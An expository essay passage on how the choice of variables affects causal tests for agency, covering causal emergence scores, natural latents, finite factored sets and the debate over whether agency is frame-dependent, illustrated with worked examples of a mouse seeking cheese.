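We can also define x′ = p and p′ = −x, which obey the same equations as x and p. When the pendulum is at rest at one end of its swing, x = 1 and p = 0, so x′ = 0 and p′ = −1, which describe a pendulum passing through the middle at full speed. The new variables always give the position and momentum that the pendulum will have a quarter of a cycle later. Nothing in the equations shows which pair is the pendulum's real position and momentum.

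Stoica applies the same reasoning to the whole quantum world. He takes any transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, such as letting time run for an hour, and applies it to the preferred division. The result is another division that has the same relation to the Hamiltonian, but in which the present state looks like the state of the world at another time. Because there are infinitely many such transformations, he concludes that there are infinitely many physically distinct choices of three-dimensional space. He extends the result to subsystems, decoherence and the large-scale classical world.

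Carroll and Singh's score is open to this objection. Their procedure calculates the score from the Hamiltonian and the proposed division, using starting states that the procedure constructs. A division shifted by an hour must therefore have the same score as the original.

A criterion could avoid such ties by also using the world's actual state. By Stoica's general theorem, if such a criterion selects a single division, that division must change with the state, so that tomorrow's division is related to tomorrow's state exactly as today's is to today's. Described this way, the world would never change, and a mouse in the middle would look the same as a mouse that had reached the cheese.

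Stoica's theorem seems compatible with the uniqueness result of Cotler and colleagues, although he presents it as a challenge to the way Carroll and Singh use that result. The uniqueness result concerns how the Hamiltonian looks under a given division of the system. In all of Stoica's alternatives the Hamiltonian looks the same, but the state looks different.

Carroll and Singh say they are looking for the most useful division. A defender could reply that the shifted divisions are equally useful because they contain the same kinds of objects under the same laws, so the mouse is still a mouse in a division shifted by an hour. This is reasonable if the question is which kinds of things exist, but it doesn't settle where the mouse is now. One could also say that people should use ordinary positions because their hands and instruments respond to them. That works in practice, but it relies on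 a fact about people that is not in the Hamiltonian or the state until someone has divided the world into parts, and Stoica questions that step.

Decoherence can't supply the division of the world into systems, because it describes what happens between a system and an environment that someone has already separated. Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, cites Wojciech Zurek, one of the main developers of decoherence theory, on this point. Zurek wrote that it is "far from clear" how to define systems given only the Hilbert space of everything and its Hamiltonian, and later adopted as an axiom that systems exist. Fields also argues that a consistent division is possible only if the parts don't interact. That would exclude almost everything physicists treat as a system, but the case against deriving the parts from decoherence doesn't depend on this stronger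 claim.

### What physics does narrow down

Physics helps much more with choosing variables if a modeller accepts the ordinary division of the world into things in space. Things directly affect only what is near them (locality), so an arrow between two distant variables must stand for a chain of events in between. Decoherence rules out variables that nobody could track, such as whether the mouse is in a particular quantum combination of left and right. The mouse's position remains a usable variable because it constantly affects the surrounding air and light.

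Conserved quantities, such as energy, are a guide to which totals are worth recording. The energy in a room changes only when heat crosses the walls or something else carries energy in or out. A bigger room has more air for each square metre of wall, so, other things being equal, its temperature changes more slowly. This makes temperature a good variable for the thermostat, unlike the movements of single air molecules.

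But these considerations leave too many lists of variables to settle the test's verdict. The blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its reading are all ordinary large-scale facts, and physics gives no reason to leave any of them out. These three variables can form seven lists, and the test's verdict is not the same for all of them. Twenty such variables could form 1,048,575 lists, even before anyone grouped their values.

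A variable can also pass the physical tests and still be useless. Total cholesterol is stable from hour to hour, can be measured with a blood test, and shows no quantum interference, yet it has no definite effect on the heart. Locality is also a poor guide to some of the clearest agents. A firm may have offices in ten countries, and the price it charges has no particular location.

Inside the mouse, too, "go left" and "creep" each cover an enormous number of brain states. The mouse's direction and pace leave equally clear traces in its surroundings, so decoherence gives no reason to choose one over the other. But whether a causal test identifies the mouse as an agent can depend on which one the modeller records.

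## Scores that claim to find the best level of description

Physics allows far too many lists of variables for a modeller to compare by hand, but a computer could score each description and report the highest. The best-known such score is effective information, which goes back to work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2001 on how strongly one part of a system affects another. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) applied it to whole systems and argued that a coarse description can score higher than the fine one it summarises, which they call causal emergence.

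Erik Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact arrangement of the air molecules would predict the reading, but many other arrangements would have produced the same one, so the room's temperature is a better answer to what caused it. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel writes that causal interpretations are not arbitrary, because the score ranks one of them best. If so, a modeller could run the test for agents on the highest-scoring description and ignore the others.

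### Four states or two

To calculate effective information (EI), an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records the next state. Then

EI = H(E) − (1/n) Σ_s H(next state | do(s)).

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and log₂ k when k outcomes are equally likely. E is the distribution of next states over all the trials. The score reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when each state leads to its own distinct next state. It is zero if every state leads to the same place, or if the next state is always completely random.

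Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always stays the same. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, and the entropy of the next state, H(E), is 2 bits. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and starting from state 4 leaves none, so the average is 1.19 bits. The fine description scores 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

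If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse description scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Hoel compares this to sending a message by setting the system's state and letting a friend read the next one. Four symbols could carry 2 bits each, but the system scrambles the first three. Using two symbols instead reduces this to 1 bit each, but both always arrive intact. Claude Shannon showed that a suitable code can make a noisy channel reliable, and Hoel regards a coarse description as such a code.

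### The mix of experiments

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain comes from testing the two descriptions with different experiments. The fine test puts the four-state system in state 4 a quarter of the time. The coarse test puts it in the same state, now labeled B, half the time. Hoel defines setting the system to A as setting it to 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so the coarse test puts it in each of those states a sixth of the time.

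| Mix of experiments | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states in a quarter of trials | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each of the two groups in half of trials | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the second mix, the fine description has H(E) = 1.79 bits and leaves 0.79 bits of uncertainty on average, so it scores 1 bit. Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, but the two descriptions tie here when both are scored with the same mix. The fine description can never score lower than the coarse one under the same mix, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

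Hoel had partly anticipated this objection in 2016. He suggested that natural influences on systems may have statistical regularities, some of which match the coarse mix. Aaronson replied that unknown influences could produce many other mixes too.

Hoel gives a stronger reply in the primer. If a modeller uses the fine mix for the coarse description, the calculated strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb will depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". If group A in the four-state system had seven states instead of three, the fine mix would put the system in B only an eighth of the time and the coarse score would fall from 0.81 to 0.54 bits, although A would still lead to A and B to B. Hoel also rejects applying the coarse mix to the fine states, because that treats the fine description as if it were coarse.

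Hoel is right that nobody should need to count atoms to describe a light switch. But someone who has the fine description can run any mix of experiments, including the coarse one, which yields a full bit. The four-state example therefore shows that testing every state equally often is a poor way to study this system, not that the fine description leaves out anything the coarse one contains. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the only good measure of causal strength, or the best one.

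### A high score for a bad grouping

States 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects, so merging them loses nothing. Hoel points out that merged states don't need to be equivalent. In one of his eight-state systems, the best description merges seven states with different effects and raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

These scores can mislead, as in the case of the mouse that can walk or creep. It lands on its chosen side 95% of the time if it creeps and 75% if it walks. We can compute the score with the mouse's choice as the cause and its position as the effect, as Hoel does with a switch and a bulb.

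| Options on the modeller's list | Score |
|---|---|
| creep right, walk right, walk left, creep left | 0.45 bits |
| creep right, walk, creep left | 0.48 bits |
| right, left | 0.39 bits |
| creep, walk | 0 bits |

Of the fifteen ways to group the four options, the one in the second row has the highest score. It merges walking right with walking left, although they have opposite effects. "Walk" has the same defect as total cholesterol, since making the mouse walk doesn't determine where it tends to land. Hoel's definition settles this only by convention, by making the mouse walk right in half of the trials and left in the other half.

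The score rises because a third of the experiments now involve walking, instead of half, and walking has less predictable results than creeping. With the same share of walking, the four separate options would score 0.54 bits. Hoel also allows a modeller to leave out states. A list with only the two ways of creeping scores 0.71 bits, but the model then can't describe a mouse that walks.

How the mouse's options are grouped changes what the causal test for agents labels a decision. When the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the mouse switches from walking right to walking left. With the top-scoring grouping, the modeller records "walk" both times and sees the share of walking trials that end on the right fall from 75% to 25%. The test then labels both the mouse's choice and its position as decisions. With all four options listed separately, it labels only the choice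 as a decision.

### How long to wait before looking

The best grouping also depends on the time between setting a state and recording the next one. Suppose a mouse is in the left half of a cage, the right half, or a separate box that it never leaves. In the cage, it changes halves in 10% of minutes.

| Time between setting and recording | Left half, right half and box | Cage and box |
|---|---|---|
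| 1 minute | 1.27 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 minutes | 0.97 bits | 1 bit |

A modeller who looks one minute ahead should list the two halves separately, and using that model to calculate what happens over five minutes still leaves it with three places. A modeller who starts by looking five minutes ahead should merge the halves. The two end up with different variables, even though they studied the same mouse and used the same score. The score therefore can't determine how long a round lasts, and the length of a round decided whether the thermostat and the language model adapted.

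### The revised score

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) no longer picks a single winning scale, because a computer, for example, works at the level of its circuits, its machine code and its operating system. He also replaces effective information with determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when different states have different effects. For n states, the result equals effective information divided by log₂ n.

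Hoel starts from the fine description, merges states step by step, and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. For the four-state system, one such path is this:

| Description | Effective information | Revised score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separately | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

The two gains add up to 0.59, which is the amount of causal emergence. Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path and calls this emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a two-step path.

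Hoel says that emergence in this version doesn't depend on testing every state equally often, and this holds in the four-state system. Under the coarse mix, which had produced a tie, the fine description now scores 0.5 and the coarse one still scores 1. Both descriptions still transmit one bit. The coarse one scores higher because the revised score divides that bit by the number of bits the states could carry, which is 2 for four states and 1 for two.

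This division removes a difference that Hoel had earlier counted in favour of effective information. In 2016, he compared a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Effective information was 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial, and he argued that the dial has correspondingly greater causal influence. The revised score is 1 for both. Hoel writes that modellers who want a single scale with many states can put the size back into the calculation, so they have to decide how much weight to give detail before they can use the score to rank anything.

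They also have to choose a path, since merging 1 with 2 first is no better than merging 2 with 3 first. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) removes this choice by comparing each grouping with every finer one that can be merged into it, and keeping only those that beat all of these. In one of the paper's systems, which has five states, the procedure keeps five of the 52 possible groupings, and the largest gain belongs to the one that separates the starting state, the cycle and the end states. For the four-state system, it keeps the fine description, the three groupings that merge two of the first three states, and the grouping into A and B.

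Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number grows so quickly with more states that larger systems need shortcuts. The 2025 survey *Emergence* notes that Hoel's theory requires a strategy for grouping states beforehand.

Jansma and Hoel assume that the finest description and the exact probability of every transition are already known. They describe the whole system by a single state at each moment and acknowledge that a table of transitions doesn't determine the system's parts or their mechanisms. The test for agents needs those parts, so someone would still have to divide the chosen states into variables. There may be several ways to do this, as there were for dividing the quantum system into qubits.

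### A peak at the middle scale

In *A Law of Emergence*, Chen (2025) claims that effective information reaches a maximum at an intermediate scale in a broad class of grid systems whose parts affect only their neighbours. The scale is the width of the square blocks over which the modeller averages. Averaging over larger blocks removes more noise, but an influence can travel only a limited distance in one time step, so a very large block can't respond as a whole.

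Chen simulated two systems on 64-by-64 grids. One was the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which each square points up or down. The other had 400 simulated creatures that communicate by changing their surroundings, like ants laying trails.

| Width of block | Magnet | Ants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 bits | 0.630 bits |
| 2 | 0.197 bits | 0.760 bits |
| 4 | 0.685 bits | 0.755 bits |
| 8 | 1.316 bits | 0.860 bits |
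| 16 | 1.458 bits | 0.745 bits |
| 32 | 1.084 bits | 0.725 bits |

The magnet has a clear peak at a width of 16. The evidence for the ants is not as decisive as Chen says. The peak is 0.10 bits above the score for blocks of width 2, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.07 bits. The main derivation also has a gap. It shows that a lower bound on effective information has a peak, but effective information itself could keep rising while the bound falls.

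Chen fixes in advance the shape of the blocks, the use of averages and the length of the time step, and expects the peak to move if the time step changes. So even a general law of this kind would give the best block size only for one way of making blocks.

### Agents at the peak

An unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes looking for agents where effective information is highest. The modeller calculates effective information for many groupings and picks the one that scores highest. A learning program then finds a network of parts that exchange messages and would produce the observed behaviour. The method treats clusters with many internal links and few external ones as agents.

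The boundary of such a cluster is a Markov blanket, a set of states that carries all the influence between inside and outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The draft argues that natural selection favours systems that control their own future, and that systems with a clear boundary have the most control. It concludes, without reporting an experiment, that in systems under selection these boundaries form at the scale with the highest score.

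The examples above give some reasons to doubt the conclusion. In the four-state system the score is highest for A and B, neither of which adapts to anything, although this system has not been under selection. Chen's ants are a harder case because they are modelled on evolved animals. There is about one ant for every ten squares, so a block of 8 by 8 squares contains six on average. If the peak is real, it is at the scale of a small group, and a modeller who looked for agents there would miss the individual ants.

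A more basic problem is that the score uses a single table of transitions. Like MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness, it can't distinguish a mouse that always goes right from one that would adapt if the cheese were no longer mostly on the right. Selection could have produced either mouse, because flexibility has no advantage when the cheese never moves.

Someone could use the score to choose the variables and then run the causal test on them, as in the example of the creeping mouse. Neither Hoel's 2016 paper nor the draft does this. The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* describes an attempt to find agents in data by looking for Markov blankets. Its author knew of no earlier program that did so, but the method still looks for boundaries rather than rules that adapt.

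### Summaries for a chosen target

Another approach gives up on finding the best description of a whole system and asks which details matter for a particular outcome. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, take a set of variables X and a target Y. They look for a shorter summary T of X that still gives as much control over Y as the modeller wants. The best summary minimises

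I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about X. The second is the number of bits by which setting T reduces the uncertainty about Y. The modeller chooses β, the number of bits of description that one bit of control is worth.

One example summarizes the mutations at four positions in a mouse gene, with body mass as the target. Some mutations are more common in wild mice, which are lighter than laboratory mice for other reasons. An older method based on correlations would keep those mutations in the summary. The causal version keeps only what would change body mass if someone altered the gene.

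The method gives a different variable for each target in the creeping-or-walking mouse example. If the mouse tries its four options equally often, recording only direction takes 1 bit instead of 2 and keeps 0.39 of the 0.45 bits of control over where the mouse lands. Direction therefore scores higher than the full list of options unless β is above about 16. If the target is whether the cheese has gone before the mouse arrives, the best summary is pace, because the two ways of creeping have the same effect, as do the two ways of walking.

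Even when the target is the cheese itself, the summary depends on how likely the cheese is to be on each side. When the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, direction matters most. When it is equally likely to be on either side, creeping succeeds 45% of the time and walking 50%, whichever way the mouse goes, so the summary contains only pace. An experimenter who could only switch the chance of the cheese being on the right between 90% and 10% found no agent when pace and success were the variables. Like Kinney and Watson's rule for grouping options, the method gives a summary suited to only one setting of the world.

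The modeller also has to say how an instruction such as "walk" divides into detailed actions. Simoes and colleagues give every detailed action equal weight in practice, as Hoel does. Their experiments check whether the summaries capture the causal relations between X and Y. A modeller who used the summaries to search for agents would have to name a target first, but the causal test is supposed to discover, among other things, what the system cares about.

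### Variables that two observers share

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell begin by asking when two people who describe the world differently can translate each other's variables. A latent variable is not recorded directly, but a model uses it to explain the records. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions. First, once someone knows the variable's value, knowing one part of the record doesn't help them predict another. Second, they can work out the variable's value from any single part of the record.

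Suppose a mouse wears a collar that logs its direction and pace, while a camera logs its direction and the location of the cheese. The mouse can't see the cheese, and its pace has nothing to do with its direction. Direction is then a natural latent, because either record reveals it, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about the camera's record from the collar's.

The theorem concerns two observers who make the same predictions about the records but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose Alice uses direction, while Bob uses a variable that meets the first condition, so that the collar's and camera's records are independent once his variable is known. If the direction were still uncertain given Bob's variable, the collar's record would show it and so give information about the camera's record, which contradicts their independence. Bob's variable must therefore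 determine the direction, though it may also contain more, such as the mouse's mood. If it meets the second condition too, direction also determines Bob's variable, and the two variables can differ only in how their values are labeled.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which is useful because the exact conditions are strict. Suppose a mouse on the ice chooses left or right at random and lands on the chosen side 75% of the time. No nontrivial fact about its choice can be determined with certainty from its position, so the choice and the position have no exact natural latent. But if the parts of the record are two batches of a thousand trials, either batch gives an estimate of the slip rate with an error of one or two percentage points. The slip rate is then approximately a natural latent. It is also the mechanism of the mouse's position, so with this division of the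 record, the method finds one of the rules that the causal test needs.

Dividing the record differently can make a natural latent disappear. Grouping the four entries from the collar and the camera by subject instead of by device puts both records of the direction in one part, and the pace and the location of the cheese in the other. These two parts are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information. The two observers must therefore agree on how to divide the record before the theorem can guarantee that their variables match.

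If they do agree, the theorem rules out some disagreements between modellers. Renaming a variable's values doesn't change the labels the causal test gives, so two modellers who list the same natural latents should get the same labels. But the conditions don't specify which latents to list. In the thermometer example, two modellers could agree exactly on what "blueprint", "thermometer" and "correct reading" mean, and one could still leave out the blueprint.

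### Starting from outcomes

Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets doesn't take any variables as given. It starts from a finite set of possible outcomes and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. Suppose that the mouse on the ice goes right 80% of the time and slips 25% of the time, whichever way it goes. There are four outcomes:

| Choice | Position | Slipped | Share of trials |
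|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 60% |
| right | left | yes | 20% |
| left | left | no | 15% |
| left | right | yes | 5% |

A factorisation is a set of questions about the outcome such that every combination of answers fits exactly one outcome. For example, "Which way did it choose?" and "Did it slip?" form a factorisation. The choice and the position also form one, as do the position and the slip. A single question that separates all four outcomes is a trivial factorisation. Garrabrant defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of questions in the factorisation whose answers determine that variable. Two variables are independent if their histories share no questions, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

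The data can now rule out some factorisations, because the two basic questions must be independent. The choice and the position are not independent, since the mouse usually lands on the side it chose. The position and the slip are not independent either, since the mouse slipped in 57% of trials that ended on the left and only 8% of those that ended on the right. The choice and the slip are independent in the table, so they can be the basic questions. The history of the position then contains both, so the choice comes before the position. This recovers the direction of the arrow from D to X without an intervention.

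The modeller still has to supply the set of outcomes, and the theory can't use a distinction that the set leaves out. The conclusion also depends on which variables are exactly independent, so coincidences can hide the order. If the mouse went right exactly half the time, its position would also be independent of the slip, and the data would no longer favour either factorisation.

The same table can describe the rules instead of single trials. Suppose an experimenter sets up many long runs. In 80% of them the cheese is mostly on the right, and in an independently chosen 25% the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. A mouse that adapts learns to go right if the cheese is mostly on the right and the ice is normal, or if both are reversed. Its rule depends on the cheese and the ice exactly as the position depended on the choice and the slip. By the same reasoning, the cheese rule and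 the slip rule both come before the decision rule, which matches the two arrows into the decision rule that Algorithm 1 finds.

These arrows don't show which of the two rules the mouse responds to for its own sake. The causal test determines this by cutting variables off from their children. The arrows could show it only if the original set of outcomes included runs with those links cut and someone knew which runs they were.

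## Whether a verdict relative to a description can be objective

Physics and the formal scores both leave a modeller with several acceptable lists of variables. Natural latents, which two observers must share, don't show which of those latents to list. Careful modellers can therefore keep disagreeing. One lists the bandit learner's memory and finds no agent, while another leaves it out and finds one, and both run the test correctly. Some researchers conclude that a system is an agent only relative to someone's choices. Others reply that a verdict that depends on those choices wouldn't be about the system at all.

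### Four choices before the verdict

David Abel and colleagues make the most general argument for relativity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Building on work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, they define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

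For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. An engineer can likewise draw an artificial agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change the agent's best policy. For the goal, they point out that any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if it wanted 20°C, so an observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out meaningless goals. For adaptation, they note that a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adapting if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the whole mapping from inputs to outputs counts.

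A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues say that the causal test by Kenton and colleagues identifies roughly which parts of a causal model are sources of action in this sense. They argue that the test's verdict depends entirely on which variables the modeller chose, and that this choice is separate from whether the system acts. They conclude that the source of action depends on an arbitrary earlier choice. They claim that in some cases the test identifies an agent under one plausible list of variables and rules one out under another.

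*Discovering Agents* doesn't work through any such case. The thermometer in its appendix is not one, because all three of the thermometer's lists contain exactly one agent and only the labels change. The bandit learner is such a case, so the paper's claim is true, but this evidence comes from outside the paper.

The verdict depends on the system as well as on the choice of variables. A modeller can describe the firm by its price and profit, and the rock by its size and the flow of water. Both models have two variables and one arrow, yet the firm passes the test and the rock fails. The test is also an odd measure of the source of action, because it checks something closer to whether a system has a goal and adapts to it. For example, the thermostat on the wall produces its own signal but fails the test.

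The conclusion is also broader than the claims behind it. Abel and colleagues conclude that the agency of any system is relative to a frame, but they claim only that the list of variables matters in some cases and that the standard of adaptation matters for many systems. If a system failed one of the four conditions in every frame, it would not be an agent in any of them. They could reply that a measurement needs a frame even when all frames give the same answer. For example, nobody can measure a speed without a frame, yet light in a vacuum has the same speed in every inertial frame. But needing a frame doesn't threaten a verdict's objectivity if the verdict is the same in every frame.

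### What velocity has and agency lacks

A passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train that is moving at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and nothing about the passenger determines which figure to use. But an exact rule connects the two. If a second frame moves at velocity u relative to the first, a velocity v in the first becomes

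v′ = v − u

in the second. The rule also works backwards, so an observer loses nothing by choosing one frame over another. At speeds close to that of light, Einstein's version replaces it and is just as exact. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether the passenger's coffee spills when the driver brakes.

A frame can be arbitrary, in that the system doesn't dictate it, without making the answers a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues seem to need only this weak sense of arbitrariness. In their claim about causal variables, they refer to "plausible choices", which implies that some choices are not plausible, and they ask which principles for selecting frames are defensible. If any frame were as good as any other, that question would have no answer.

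There is a partial rule for converting verdicts about agents from one choice of variables to another. Someone who has a model with a long list of variables can calculate the mechanisms of a model with a shorter list, then run the two algorithms again. The second thermometer modeller's P(T), for example, followed from the first modeller's rules. The changed verdicts in the earlier examples came from calculations of this kind, so they are as predictable as the passenger's two velocities. But the calculation requires knowing how an experimenter would set each variable on the shorter list. There is no single answer for total cholesterol, whereas a passenger has a definite velocity relative to every train.

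A modeller can't work out the model with the longer list of variables from the one with the shorter list, because the shorter list leaves out detail. Suppose one mouse follows an actor and a critic, and another has a single learning program with no separate parts. If the modeller records only the choice, the position and the reward, the two mice can have identical models. The test finds two agents in the first mouse's program when the modeller adds the critic's table and the two scores, but nobody could calculate this from the short model, since it could equally describe the second mouse.

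The facts that stay the same in every frame are also less useful here than in physics. The results of a fully described experiment don't depend on who describes it, so both modellers of the bandit, for example, predict the same pulls in round two. But those results don't include a verdict on what is an agent.

One could instead say that a system contains an agent if the test finds one using at least one acceptable list of variables. James Woodward made a related change to his definition of a cause, which was relative to a set of variables in 2003 but not in 2008. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version, and suggests that the change attracted little attention because it seemed a harmless way to keep causes objective. This kind of definition would be useless for velocity, since everything moves relative to something. For agents it does separate some cases,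 because the mouse and the bandit learner pass and a rock that nobody chose does not. But it doesn't determine how many agents there are or what they want. To show that a system contains no agent, a modeller would have to try every acceptable list, and someone would first have to decide which lists are acceptable.

The simplest remedy is to include the frame in the statement, as physicists do. "31 metres per second relative to the track" is true for everybody, including people on the train. In the same way, both modellers can accept that the bandit learner is an agent relative to one list and not relative to the other. For the causal test, a modeller can specify the whole frame, which consists of the variables, the division into objects and mechanisms, the permitted experiments and the time allowed for adapting. Abel and colleagues can't yet do this for their broader notion. They suggest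 that a boundary could be a cut in a graph or a Markov blanket, but leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

### An objection and a rival measure

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence. They object that it "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They make this objection in a two-sentence footnote without further argument, but the rest of the paper suggests why it matters to them. Some of them work with lab-grown neurons, and they think that a minimal form of agency may be a precondition of moral status. It would be strange if a dish of neurons stopped meeting that precondition because a modeller removed a variable from the model.

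The comparison with velocity partly answers this. A passenger's velocity relative to the track is a fact about the passenger and the track, not about anybody's perspective. But the moral worry remains, because nobody's rights depend on their velocity. If something important depends on whether a system is an agent, people need to know which frame is relevant, and they can't learn that from accurate statements about each frame.

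Kagan and colleagues propose a measure that is meant to depend only on the system. They sort systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule that combines it with the input stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III is not enough. The simplest Class III system obeys, apart from noise,

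output_t = F_t(input_t) and F_{t+1} = G(F_t, output_t).

Here F_t is the rule at time t, and G is the way the rule changes.

Kagan and colleagues' example of Class II is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Suppose its resistance can vary between 100 ohms and 10 ohms (the numbers are invented). Then 10 volts produces 0.1 amperes at one time and 1 ampere at another. Kagan and colleagues call the changing quantity a state, and say that the rule stays fixed because the equation containing that state never changes. But a modeller could equally say that the rule is "divide the voltage by 100" at one time and "divide it by 10" at another. By their own equations, how the state changes depends only on its present value and the current flowing, which is the output. The ideal memristor therefore satisfies the two equations for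 Class III.

Changing the description can also move a device from Class III to Class II. Their Class III example is a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts how strongly it responds, and the equations for that adjustment have fixed settings. If the modeller counts the adjustable strength as part of the state, nothing is left that changes the rule, and the device belongs in Class II. This is the same choice as whether to list the bandit learner's memory.

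When Kagan and colleagues applied a repeating voltage, the ideal memristor kept retracing the same loop of voltage and current, while the adaptive one's loop slowly drifted. This difference is real, and any observer who repeats the experiment should find it. But it is a difference between fast and slow change, and someone has to decide how slow a change must be to count as a change of rule. To detect the difference, Kagan and colleagues also measured each device's response over 4-second windows, and they warn that too long a window can smooth out real adaptation. On their view, at most one of two modellers who disagree about a system can be right, but the two would first have to agree on what counts as state and how long to watch the system.

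### Fit, and patterns that are really there

Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Abel and colleagues by concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a model fits a system. They ask what counts as wanting cheese. A mouse might want cheese with olives but not cheese alone, or it might have learned to look for something yellow without representing cheese.

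They think looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained two kinds of detector to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than guessing. They infer that a goal leaves no unique trace in the weights. A better detector might still succeed, since they tried only two kinds on two artificial tasks. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a quick look at a program's insides will show two modellers which of them is right.

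The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests a more subjective view than the paper's argument supports. How well a given model fits a given system doesn't depend on who is judging. According to the paper, measures of goal-directedness can still be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them, which comes close to including the frame in the claim. Two modellers who disagreed could then both be right, if each one's description predicted well in its own setting.

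Dennett defended a position between these two in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. Whether such a description exists is a fact about the data, even if nobody ever finds it. He imagined a chess-playing computer built from live squares in the Game of Life. Calculating its next move square by square would take an enormous effort, but someone who assumed it was trying to win could predict the move in moments. When the description lists every square, the causal test finds no agent in this computer, but the player is still a real pattern by Dennett's standard.

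Dennett accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern, and that an observer may choose between them on practical grounds. Suppose a mouse goes right in 90% of 1,000 trials, and the cheese is independently on the right in 90% of them. Listing the mouse's choices takes 1,000 bits. A modeller who predicts "right" every time needs only about 469 bits to record the exceptions. Another modeller, who already knows where the cheese was, predicts "towards the cheese". This is correct 82% of the time, and recording the exceptions takes about 680 bits. Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both patterns are real.

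If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, and the mouse behaves as before, "towards the cheese" is correct only 18% of the time. So a real pattern in a record of behaviour can be a poor guide to what the mouse is trying to do, and a modeller needs a record that includes such experiments. With such a record, Dennett's standard lets modellers settle some disputes. In the thermometer example, it favours "the designer wants correct readings" over "the designer wants Celsius thermometers" as a description of the combined record from both countries. It doesn't settle the dispute over the bandit, since both descriptions predict the same pulls.

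### Agency at a higher level

The philosopher Christian List thinks that agents are as real as anything else that science needs. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he argues that free will is a real higher-level phenomenon, even if the fundamental laws are deterministic. A post of the same name on The Brains Blog sets out the principle that we have good reason to think an entity is real if our best explanations require it and it is compatible with the rest of science. Biologists believe in cells for this reason, and few people doubt that markets and weather exist.

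The principle implies that the mouse in the grid may still be an agent even though the complete list of squares doesn't include one. An explanation based on what the mouse wants covers every way of moving the cheese, while an explanation that mentions only squares has to be worked out again for each move. A modeller who describes the grid and one who describes the mouse are therefore working at different levels, and both can be right.

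The bandit learner is a harder case. The model that includes its memory predicts everything the shorter model does, and also what the learner will do if someone alters the memory. So people can explain its behavior without treating it as an agent, at least where they can read the memory, as they can in a program but not in a mouse. Whether an agent is real then seems to depend on what people can find out. List could reply that even a complete account of the memory wouldn't show what this learner has in common with a mouse or a firm that adapts in the same way. That seems a good reason to keep the concept of an agent, but it supports keeping both models rather than choosing one.

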